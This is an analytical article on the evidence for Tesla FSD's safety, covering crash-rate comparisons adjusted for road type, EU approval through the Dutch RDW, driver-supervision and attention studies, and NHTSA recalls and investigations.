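A crash can destroy the equipment that should report it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it never received data. The effect on the headline rate is probably small, because 50 lost records would raise the October count of 1,579 by only 3%, but the lost records could still be a large share of the fatal crashes. Records are also missing for manually driven Teslas, so the error partly cancels in the comparison with them, but not in the comparison with the US average.

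Tesla's definitions leave out some other serious crashes. If a two-tonne car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, Tesla counts this as neither a major nor a minor collision. Tesla acknowledges that federal death records include some crashes that deploy no restraint or are hard for a car to detect. The omission applies to manual driving too, so it could favour either FSD or human drivers, depending on which are better at avoiding pedestrians.

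The five-second rule is more likely to favour FSD. Federal reporting goes back 30 seconds before the crash, and Koopman says that drivers surprised by a dangerous situation can take much longer than five seconds to understand it and respond. If a driver takes over from FSD in a bad position and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash under manual driving instead of FSD. A 30-second window would count some unrelated crashes against FSD, since a car at 60 miles an hour travels half a mile in that time. The size of the effect is unknown, but Tesla could show it by publishing the rates for both windows.

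Tesla gives no figures for deaths, saying that the car's automatic record does not show whether anyone was hurt. Koopman replies that Tesla has other sources, including lawsuits, its own insurance business and the injury reports it must send to NHTSA. He suspects Tesla would publish a low death rate if it had one. That is speculation, but the missing figures matter because a system could prevent many ordinary crashes and still cause a few very severe ones.

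### Federal crash reports and the redactions

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), these are crashes that hurt or killed someone or led to a tow. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total.

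That share does not mean Tesla's systems are worse. Lambert believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's. Tesla adds, in an FAQ quoted in a forum thread, that its cars report crashes automatically, while other makers often hear of a crash only when a customer complains or sues. But according to TeslaMagz, investigators found that Tesla submitted some reports months late, when the rule allowed up to five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its reporting system and says it has fixed the fault.

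Tesla redacts three items in nearly all its crash reports as confidential business information: the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was approved for the road. Lambert found that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Redacting the software version weakens a statistical argument the most, because outsiders can't compare one release with the next.

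Some details remain visible, such as the city, the time and the car's speed, and Lambert uses them to match reports with local news. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla reports for July 2026, the most in any month, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, a Model 3 turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died.

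Such counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Tesla's public counter rose by about 8.5 billion miles between February and late October, or roughly a billion a month. At RAND's human death rate, a billion miles of driving would result in about 11 deaths. Seven deaths in a record month are therefore not evidence that the systems are deadlier than average driving, or that they are safer than other new cars. Four crashes are also too few to estimate a rate.

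Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised this lack of mileage data in a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) published on 16 June. They repeated the objections about vehicle age, tow-away crashes, the five-second rule and lost transmissions, drawing on Reuters and Koopman. They also pointed out that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to submit the number of cars or miles behind their crash reports. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies. The senators asked the agency to collect miles, road types and the data behind any public safety claim, and to explain why it lets Tesla redact the details.

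### Whether the rate worsened in 2026

On 24 November the blogger Motorhead (2026) claimed in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that FSD's miles per collision had fallen significantly as city driving grew, and that the decline was visible even in Tesla's own reports.

By contrast, Tesla's overall distance between major collisions rose in each edition in the table, from 5.11 million miles to 6.01 million. The rate of major collisions therefore fell by 15% (95% interval about 7% to 22%), a change unlikely to be due to chance.

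The blog is probably right that city driving has grown. It puts the share of miles driven off highways at 36% in the November 2025 edition and 42% in the October 2026 edition. Amar Ujala reported two readings of Tesla's counter that fit this, with about 41% of the miles added during November 2026 driven in cities. More city driving should make the average worse. At the November 2025 rates, moving from 36% to 42% would have cut the distance between major collisions from 5.1 million miles to about 4.8 million, but Tesla reported an improvement.

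NHTSA's data are less favourable to Tesla, but they do not show a significant rise in the crash rate. By the blog's count, Tesla reported 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments for January to September 2026, 414 of them off highways. The blog's growth rates imply about 350 for the same months of 2025, so the number rose 2.7-fold. The miles in Tesla's twelve-month totals rose 2.6-fold between the two editions. Together these imply a crash rate about 4% higher, with a margin of roughly 13% either way from chance alone.

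This check is rough because the periods do not match exactly and the federal counts include Autopilot crashes, while Tesla's mileage covers only FSD. If owners moved from Autopilot to FSD during the year, crashes on FSD grew faster than the combined count, and the blog could be partly right. The software versions that Tesla redacts would help separate the two systems' crashes.

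## Tesla's evidence for approval in Europe

To release a system like FSD in the European Union, a carmaker needs type approval, an official certificate that a vehicle or system meets the technical rules. FSD did not meet the rules, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the type-approval regulation, which allows exceptions for new technology. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*, a national authority can grant a temporary permit for technology with a comparable level of safety, then ask the EU to extend the permit to every member state.

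Tesla applied through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and published its evidence as an online dossier of eight studies. The dossier includes separate collision counts for four classes of road.

### The rules that FSD did not fit

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Apart from the conflict between a learned driving path and rules written for predictable software, Tesla objects that many paragraphs restrict what the system may do and when. It asked for five exemptions:

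1. On highways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor them.
2. FSD may do the same on other roads.
3. FSD may start a manoeuvre even if the monitoring system has detected inattention or is warning the driver.
4. FSD may exceed the regulation's limits on sideways acceleration.
5. In certain cases, FSD may exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

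Tesla cites its overall collision rates and fixed-route tests in six cities in support of all five requests. It also cites studies of drivers' attention for the third request and counts of hard cornering for the fourth.

For the first two, Tesla compared lane changes in North America between 6 October and 26 November 2025. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, and manual drivers had 528 in 106 million, so FSD's rate was 99% lower. On other roads it was 95% lower. FSD's overall reduction in minor collisions is much smaller, at about half on each class of road. FSD may be particularly good at changing lanes, but people who have it may also change lanes by hand when traffic is difficult. Tesla also doesn't explain how it counts a lane change that the system starts and the driver finishes.

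For the fifth request, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test cars. In each, the car was exceeding the speed limit the system had detected, and other traffic was going the same way. Tesla removed the samples with slow traffic, which left 680. In 12 of these, the Tesla was faster than the median of the surrounding cars, and it was never faster than the fastest. Tesla argues that following traffic corrects for speed limits that the system has misread. However, the study compares the car only with other traffic, not with the legal limit, so it doesn't measure how often FSD speeds or how it behaves on an empty road.

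### What RDW examined

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) notes that the approval was valid only in the Netherlands. RDW says it had tested the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. According to Alvarez's *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (2026), the assessment included 1.8 million km of data and more than 1,000 test runs.

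RDW also took part in an audit of the collision data, which Tesla froze in October 2025 for the audit. The auditors spent several months checking whether Tesla had assigned each crash to the right group, removing duplicates and comparing the records with the cars' telemetry. This makes the crash counts more trustworthy, but it can't establish that the FSD miles and the manual miles were driven in equally dangerous conditions.

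In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW says FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" because it strictly monitors the driver. Tesla's collision study does not test this claim, because it compares FSD only with manual driving. RDW also says that proper use of driver assistance systems contributes to road safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group, replied in a letter to ministers that no public evidence supported this. It added that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

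Nearly all the collision data in the dossier came from the American version of FSD, because Tesla had not yet released FSD to European customers when RDW approved it. The data are therefore indirect evidence about the European version, which RDW said was "NOT comparable" with the American one, as GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reported.

### Other countries' decisions and objections

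Other member states can recognise the Dutch approval without waiting for the EU. According to Alvarez, the first four to do so were Lithuania on 20 May, Estonia on 29 May, Denmark on 9 June and Belgium on 10 June. Slovenia and the Czech Republic had joined by September, when UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* reported that the seven countries, including the Netherlands, had about 12% of the EU's population.

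*EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, says nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands in approving the system by late November, with Italy the largest. EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The responsible committee had met twice without voting, and the Commission postponed its next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, says the committee could vote then and that Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving".

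Speed is the most common objection. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked the EU to reject two functions. One, Speed Offset, let a driver set the car's maximum speed up to 50% above the detected limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* quotes the paragraph of Regulation 171 that forbids such a setting, and reports ETSC's view that the Article 39 exemption did not cover it. Tesla's own list of five requests supports that view, since the fifth is about adjusting to traffic and none mentions an offset set by the driver.

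ETSC also criticized Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts the maximum speed to the car's surroundings. ETSC accepts using road layout and markings to work out the limit, but not the speed of other cars, since their drivers may be speeding.

On 3 November, RDW said it had approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum offset to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). All the European customer data Tesla has published so far predate this change.

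FSD can also speed without either function. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km with FSD in July. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. It often displayed a limit of 50 km/h even after recognising the 30 km/h sign. The group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, responded that the driver remains fully responsible and that Tesla's data show significant potential to prevent accidents.

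Officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned the name "Full Self-Driving" and how the system handles speed limits and icy roads, according to EVMagz. Denmark approved the system anyway, but France rejected it in July. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports later tests at UTAC, a French vehicle-testing company. In September Germany had reservations about the speed offset, city driving and the driver's responsibility, according to Motori Magazine's *UE blocca l’autorizzazione al Full Self‑Driving di Tesla*. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 7 October the German transport minister was backing fast approval across the EU.

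Collision statistics can't settle whether FSD obeys traffic law, because a car can speed regularly and still crash rarely. They are relevant to the Flemish ministry's other point, that the system prevents accidents.

### Adjusting the collision rates for road type

From January to October 2025, North American Teslas on FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 in 24,990 million miles, or 0.507 per million. The crude ratio of the two rates is 0.39, which looks like a 61% reduction.

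Part of this gap exists because FSD drivers spent more of their miles on highways. The adjustment multiplies the manual collision rate on each class of road by the miles FSD drove there. On highways, manual drivers had 2,430 major collisions in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. Over FSD's 1,206 million highway miles, that rate would produce 257 collisions. FSD had 142, so the highway ratio is 0.55.

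The table repeats this comparison for arterials (main through roads), urban collectors (busier streets within towns) and local access roads such as residential streets. The last column compares the same American FSD collisions with manual driving in Europe. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the ratios for each road class are Tesla's own.

| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | Expected at manual rate | Ratio to North American manual driving | Ratio to European manual driving |
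|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 257 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 92 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 321 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 82 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |
| All | 1,912 | 382 | 752 | 0.51 (0.46–0.56) | 0.88 (0.79–0.98) |

With FSD's mix of roads, manual drivers would have had about 752 major collisions. The adjusted ratio is 382/752, or 0.51, so the apparent reduction shrinks from 61% to 49%. For minor collisions, the same adjustment raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.47. The differences between FSD and manual driving are too large to be due to chance.

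The groups also differ in their cars. Tesla's FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, the version of its onboard computer that it wants to use for FSD in Europe. The manual group appears to include every Tesla with active safety features, so its cars are older on average. In the lane-change study, Tesla limited the manual group to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. Doing the same in the collision study would make the two groups' cars and owners more alike, and Tesla probably has the data for it.

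Changes over time give Tesla some further support. Between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, FSD's major-collision rate fell by 40–43% on each of the three non-highway road classes, while the rates for manual driving with active safety features changed much less. Only the fall on urban collectors is clearly larger than chance would produce, but minor collisions fell by similar amounts on all three classes, and those falls are all statistically significant. On highways, FSD's major-collision rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance. A constant difference between the groups would affect both years, so it would not cause the falls. Tesla credits its software updates, but FSD mileage also grew about 4.5-fold, so the mix of owners and trips may have changed too.

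FSD compares less favourably with manual driving in Europe. On each class of road, manually driven Teslas with active safety features have 38–45% fewer major collisions per mile in Europe than in North America. Compared with these European rates, FSD's American collision rate is no lower on highways and about 12% lower overall. Tesla claims in its summary that FSD does better on every class of road, but the highway ratio in its table is 1.002.

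FSD's advantage in Europe depends on why rates are lower there. If the roads are safer, FSD should benefit too, and its advantage could stay near one half. If European drivers are more careful, the advantage could be much smaller, because their care doesn't directly improve the network's driving, though they might supervise it better.

### Two records without a collision

Tesla's trained test drivers covered about 994,000 miles on FSD in Europe with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system. This is weak evidence, because manual driving could plausibly produce the same result. European Teslas driven manually have about 1.17 collisions per million miles, so we would expect about 1.16 over the same distance, with a chance of none of e^(−1.16), or about 31%. Weighting for the roads the test drivers used gives 1.0 expected collisions and a 35% chance of none. By the rule of three, the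 95% upper bound on the rate of collisions attributed to FSD is about 3 per million miles, more than twice the manual rate.

In the same test programme, Tesla's drivers covered nearly 2 million miles manually while collecting training data, without a collision. Tesla does not compare this with FSD's collision-free record. At customers' collision rates, about 2.3 collisions would have been expected, with a 10% chance of none. These drivers may be unusually careful, and the same care could have prevented collisions while FSD was driving.

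The customer data are stronger evidence. European customers drove 26.0 million highway miles on FSD without a collision between 10 April and 26 July 2026, according to Alvarez's July article, *Europe* (2026). Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 266.8 million highway miles. At that rate, the FSD cars would be expected to have had 8.6 collisions, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 5,000. The two groups therefore almost certainly had different collision rates, though the difference may not be due to FSD.

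The clean record ended within a month. Alvarez reports Tesla's figures to 24 August, which include three highway collisions. The table uses the same road adjustment as before, with only two classes of road.

| Roads and period | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | Expected at manual rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways, to 26 July | 26.0 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 (0–0.35) |
| Highways, to 24 August | 40.7 | 3 | 15.5 | 0.19 (0.04–0.56) |
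| Other roads, to 26 July | 14.8 | 6 | 17.0 | 0.35 (0.13–0.77) |
| Other roads, to 24 August | 22.7 | 9 | 25.0 | 0.36 (0.16–0.68) |

On all roads up to 24 August, FSD had 12 collisions, compared with about 40 expected at manual driving rates, a ratio of 0.30 (interval 0.15 to 0.52). Tesla's headline figure was 4.1 times fewer collisions, and the adjusted figure is 3.4. Earlier headline figures were 3.5 in June, for the Netherlands alone, and 5.2 in July. With so few collisions, chance would produce swings of this size, so they don't indicate that the software improved and then got worse.

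These figures have limitations that more miles of the same kind would not fix. They cover only spring and summer, so they don't show how the system performs on ice, which the Nordic authorities asked about. The FSD miles probably come disproportionately from the Netherlands, where customers had the system almost six weeks before anyone else. If Dutch roads are safer than those in the other four countries, that would bias the comparison in FSD's favour. New users may also supervise more carefully than they will after a year.

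It is also unclear how severe a crash had to be to count. The crash rate for manual driving in these figures is about 0.78 per million miles. Across Europe in 2025, the manual rate was 0.28 for major collisions and 1.17 for major and minor collisions together, so neither definition obviously fits.

RDW separately analysed 24 million km of Dutch customer driving up to mid-June and, according to Alvarez, found no "relevant incidents". Tesla reported three collisions over almost the same distance, up to 5 June. RDW and Tesla clearly used different definitions, and RDW may have excluded the collisions because another driver was at fault or because they were minor. Alvarez also says that Reuters independently verified Tesla's collision counts, but Loupia reports that there is no independent audit of the European figures.

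### How to make the comparison fairer

Differences in traffic, weather, time of day and difficulty remain within each class of road, and Tesla warns that its results are not causal estimates.

To explain the whole North American result, such differences would have to make FSD's miles about half as dangerous as manual miles on the same class of road. That is a large effect, but it is possible. In the earlier example, where owners never used FSD for the most dangerous tenth of their driving, a system with no effect on safety would show a ratio of about 0.53. To explain the European ratio of 0.30, the differences would have to make FSD's miles less than a third as dangerous as manual miles, which is harder to believe, although the ratio's interval reaches 0.52.

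Randomising who has access to FSD would solve the problem. Tesla could offer it free to a random half of the owners who want it and make the other half wait. It would then compare all driving in each group, whether or not FSD was on. If a driver switched FSD off before a difficult junction and crashed there, the crash would still count in the group with access, so drivers' choices about when to use FSD could not bias the result.

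The cost is that manual miles in the group with access dilute the effect. Suppose those owners use FSD for 40% of their miles, and it halves their collisions there. Their overall rate falls by 20%. To detect this with RAND's standards of a 5% false-pass rate and 80% power, each group must drive

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two groups' collision rates. With 1.17 and 0.94 collisions of either kind per million miles, n is about 240 million miles. Testing major collisions alone would take about a billion miles per group. European owners drove about 8.9 billion miles manually in Teslas with active safety features in 2025, so the trial on all collisions would need about 5% of that.

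The staggered approvals allow a rougher version of the same test. Owners don't choose when their country approves FSD, so Tesla could compare its whole fleet's collision rate before and after each approval. But FSD accounted for only about 7% of the miles in the August figures. Even if it prevented 70% of the collisions in those miles, the fleet's total would fall by about 5%, and chance alone can move a count of 639 by nearly 8% in either direction.

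Without an experiment, Tesla could match trips by comparing drives on the same stretch of road, at a similar hour and in similar weather, preferably by the same owner in the same car. Matching would remove most of the differences that Tesla lists, but not the driver's reason for taking over on a particular day, such as a cyclist wobbling ahead. To limit that bias, Tesla could classify each trip by whether the driver started it with FSD on, even if the driver later switched it off.

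## The supervising driver as the fallback

The collision rates for supervised FSD reflect how the car and driver perform together, and Tesla thinks this is the right thing to measure. It argues in its European dossier that FSD's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance", because an attentive driver can correct the system's errors. This argument is sound for a Level 2 product if drivers do catch the errors. But the more errors drivers catch, the less the collision record shows about the system on its own.

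### Why a supervised system need not be flawless

A network that would crash often on its own can still have a low crash rate under supervision if drivers catch nearly all of its dangerous errors.

The system can also make up for the driver's lapses. Someone driving manually who looks down may hit a car that has just braked, whereas FSD would probably brake in time. In the best case, a crash happens only when the driver and the system fail at the same time. But their failures are not entirely independent. Low sun can blind both the cameras and the driver, and drivers may look away because the system has been driving well.

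Tesla's safety design includes driver education, on-screen warnings and limits on what the system does in certain contexts, but driver monitoring matters most. A neural network uses video from a cabin camera to estimate where the driver is looking, based on their eyes and head position. The car also measures the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the driver seems inattentive, the car prompts them to watch the road or hold the wheel, and the warnings escalate if they don't respond. The last warning is "Take Over Immediately", and if the driver ignores it, the car slows to a controlled stop.

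Three of the exemptions Tesla requested in Europe relax these checks. Two of them, one for highways and one for other roads, let FSD drive without requiring hands on the wheel while the camera can see the driver. The third lets FSD start a lane change even when the driver shows signs of inattention. This is hard to reconcile with the Level 2 argument, because the car can then begin a manoeuvre when the driver is least likely to catch a mistake. Tesla argues that this rarely happens.

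### From the supervised crash rate to the unsupervised one

Let e be the rate of errors that would cause a crash if nobody intervened, and q the fraction of those errors that drivers fail to catch. The supervised crash rate s is then

s = q × e

and the rate without a driver is e = s/q. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, s was 0.20 major collisions per million miles, and the rate for manual driving was 0.51. The unsupervised rate depends entirely on q:

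| Errors that drivers miss (q) | Major collisions per million miles without a driver | Miles between collisions | Compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 5 million | 0.4 times |
| 39% | 0.51 | 2 million | the same |
| 10% | 2.0 | 500,000 | 4 times |
| 1% | 20 | 50,000 | 39 times |
| 0.1% | 200 | 5,000 | 390 times |

The system alone would match manual driving only if supervising drivers missed at least 39% of its dangerous errors. Adjusting the manual rate to FSD's mix of roads raises this threshold to 51%. The same collision record is therefore hard to use as evidence both that supervision works very well and that the unsupervised system would be safer than a human.

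The formula leaves out crashes that neither the system nor its driver could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light. If b is the rate of these crashes, the rate without a driver becomes b + (s − b)/q. Suppose half of FSD's major collisions were unavoidable, so b is 0.10 per million miles. If drivers miss 1% of the remaining errors, the unsupervised car would crash every 99,000 miles instead of every 50,000. The share of errors drivers would have to miss for the unsupervised car to match manual driving falls from 39% to 24%. If nearly all the collisions were unavoidable, the system could be excellent even if its drivers were attentive. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, so outsiders can't tell how large b is.

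Drivers also catch some kinds of error more easily than others. In every million miles, a system might make ten slow errors, such as drifting towards a kerb, of which drivers catch 99%, and 0.1 sudden errors that nobody can catch. If every uncaught error causes a crash, each kind causes 0.1 crashes per million miles, for a total of 0.2. Eliminating the sudden errors would halve the supervised crash rate, but the rate without a driver would only fall from 10.1 to 10. A large improvement in the supervised record can therefore leave the car almost as far from driverless operation as before.

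The formula also leaves out crashes that drivers cause by intervening when they shouldn't. A company that removes the driver would probably restrict where the car goes or make it more cautious, which would change e.

### Tesla's studies of attention

Estimating the unsupervised rate this way requires a value for q. Tesla has published three studies of driver attentiveness, all based on its own monitoring system, but no value for q.

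The largest dataset covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. In 2.5% of them, the monitor had warned the driver in the previous seven seconds, and in 0.6% it had specifically warned the driver to look at the road. Tesla concludes that its drivers are highly attentive.

These percentages are low, but they measure warnings rather than inattention. A driver who glances away too briefly to trigger a warning, or looks ahead while distracted, counts as attentive. Some warnings also ask drivers to hold the wheel, which they may not be doing even if they are watching the road. Tesla gives no comparable figure for manual driving. Even at 2.5%, the two months included 13 million lane changes shortly after a warning, or about 210,000 a day. Nearly all must have ended safely, since Tesla's collision counts for lane changes are tiny. That is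 some support for letting FSD continue despite a warning, but it reflects how well FSD changes lanes much more than how well drivers supervise it.

In the second study, Tesla tracked where its European test drivers looked during the five seconds before the car crossed a lane line. It compared 16,013 lane changes made using FSD with 12,294 made manually. Before moving left, 92.4% of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 90.7% of those driving manually. Before moving right, the figures were 91.8% and 81.4%. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency.

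Those drivers are trained to supervise the system and do it for a living. Tesla says it got consistent results from untrained people on demonstration drives, but they may have been unusually careful too, because such drives are short and the system was new to them. The study also counts a look at the car's screen as a relevant check, although the screen shows the map and the music as well as the surrounding traffic. More importantly, Tesla counts only lane changes made with the turn signal on, so the drivers had a cue that the car was about to move. They wouldn't have that cue if it suddenly braked or steered the wrong way.

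The third study compares signs of fatigue on North American highways. The monitor detected 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles on FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. The rate on FSD was 0.33 times the manual rate, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.36, so chance can't explain the difference.

Other factors could explain the lower count of drowsiness warnings. Tesla does not adjust for the time of day or the length of the trip, or explain how it chose these miles, which are a small part of the 1.2 billion highway miles that FSD drove in the same year. Tesla also says that its drowsiness warning looks for "fatigued driving patterns". If one of those patterns is weaving within the lane, FSD would lower the count by steering steadily, however sleepy the driver was. FSD may also make drivers less drowsy, since driving for hours is tiring and FSD does much of the work. But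 this study does not measure boredom, which can affect even a well-rested driver.

### Experiments on supervision

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a car is more varied and the driver can see why it matters, so performance may decline more slowly, but the driver is also watching a process that nearly always goes right.

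Trent Victor and colleagues came closer to measuring q in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the car in front moved aside, revealing a stationary car or a large bag in the lane, and the automation did nothing. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed, even though they had seen the object. Many of them had expected the car to deal with it.

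If FSD's drivers missed 28% of all its dangerous errors, the formula would give about 0.71 major collisions per million miles without a driver, or 1.4 times the manual rate. This is not a reliable estimate, because the experiment tested one difficult situation and most errors are probably easier to catch. But the experiment does show a weakness in gaze data, because a camera would have recorded these drivers as looking at the road.

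*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the car gave no warning or only a visual one. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres during each extra second of delay.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reported on 14 ordinary drivers who each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond to attention warnings before the warnings escalated, and the longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning. So a fall in serious warnings can mean that drivers have learned how the monitor works. The cars in the study mainly checked for force on the steering wheel,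 and camera monitoring should be harder to satisfy without watching the road.

IIHS and its sister organisation also compared crash and insurance records for BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. This shows that combining a Level 2 system with an attentive driver doesn't automatically make a car safer, even when the system works as designed. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from FSD, which does much more than those systems did.

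### Why supervision may weaken as the system improves

A driver who must correct the car every few minutes has a reason to watch it. If the network would cause a crash every 50,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on FSD would meet such an error about once in five years. If Tesla made these errors ten times rarer, the driver would meet one about once in 50 years. The driver would still see smaller mistakes, but these would become rarer too. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that people grow less vigilant as the automation handles more of the routine driving, an effect researchers call automation complacency.

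Some of the network's improvement may therefore be lost. If dangerous errors fall from 20 to 2 per million miles while the share that drivers miss rises from 1% to 5%, the supervised crash rate only halves, from 0.20 to 0.10 per million miles. If the share rises to 15% instead, the crash rate increases to 0.30 despite the better network.

This problem matters less once the system is safer than a human driver even with nobody supervising it. The dangerous period comes before that, when the network is good enough that drivers stop watching but still makes errors they need to catch. If the network makes two dangerous errors per million miles, drivers would have to catch about three quarters of them just to match the safety of manual driving.

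FSD's overall major-collision rate fell by 15% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026, so any loss of driver attention has not outweighed the gains from better software and other changes. Drivers could still have become less attentive in that time if e fell faster than q rose.

### The Autopilot recall and the Benavides verdict

Tesla's older Autopilot system also relied on the supervising driver as its fallback. In December 2023, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles (according to Digital Trends). The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks.

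When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it described 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. These crashes can't be used to estimate q, because nobody knows how many similar errors drivers caught, but they show that the warnings had failed to keep many drivers attentive. Some updated cars had also crashed, so NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the update had fixed the problem.

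One of the most expensive failures of supervision took place in Florida on 25 April 2019, when George McGee bent down to pick up his phone while driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation from the company, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

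In November 2026, Tesla urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict, saying that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has also said that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The family argues that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash, according to an earlier report (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

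The jury's division of responsibility reflects that both sides can be partly right. McGee was not supervising the car, but Tesla's safety argument relies on keeping drivers attentive, so driver inattention is one of the failures the design has to handle. The verdict concerns one crash on an older system, so it is not evidence about FSD's crash rate.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla in California drove through a closed section of Interstate 80, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. If the driver's account is correct, the network failed to respond to the closure, the driver could not correct it because he was asleep, and the monitor did not stop the car in time.

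### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

Two open NHTSA investigations bear on whether FSD gives drivers a fair chance to intervene. The older one began in October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. But in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

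Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal November 2023 crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. Tesla also described limitations in its data, which NHTSA believes may have led the company to under-report such crashes. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six more crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the case covers 3.2 million vehicles, and that nearly all of the 55 documents on its public page are redacted or requests for redaction.

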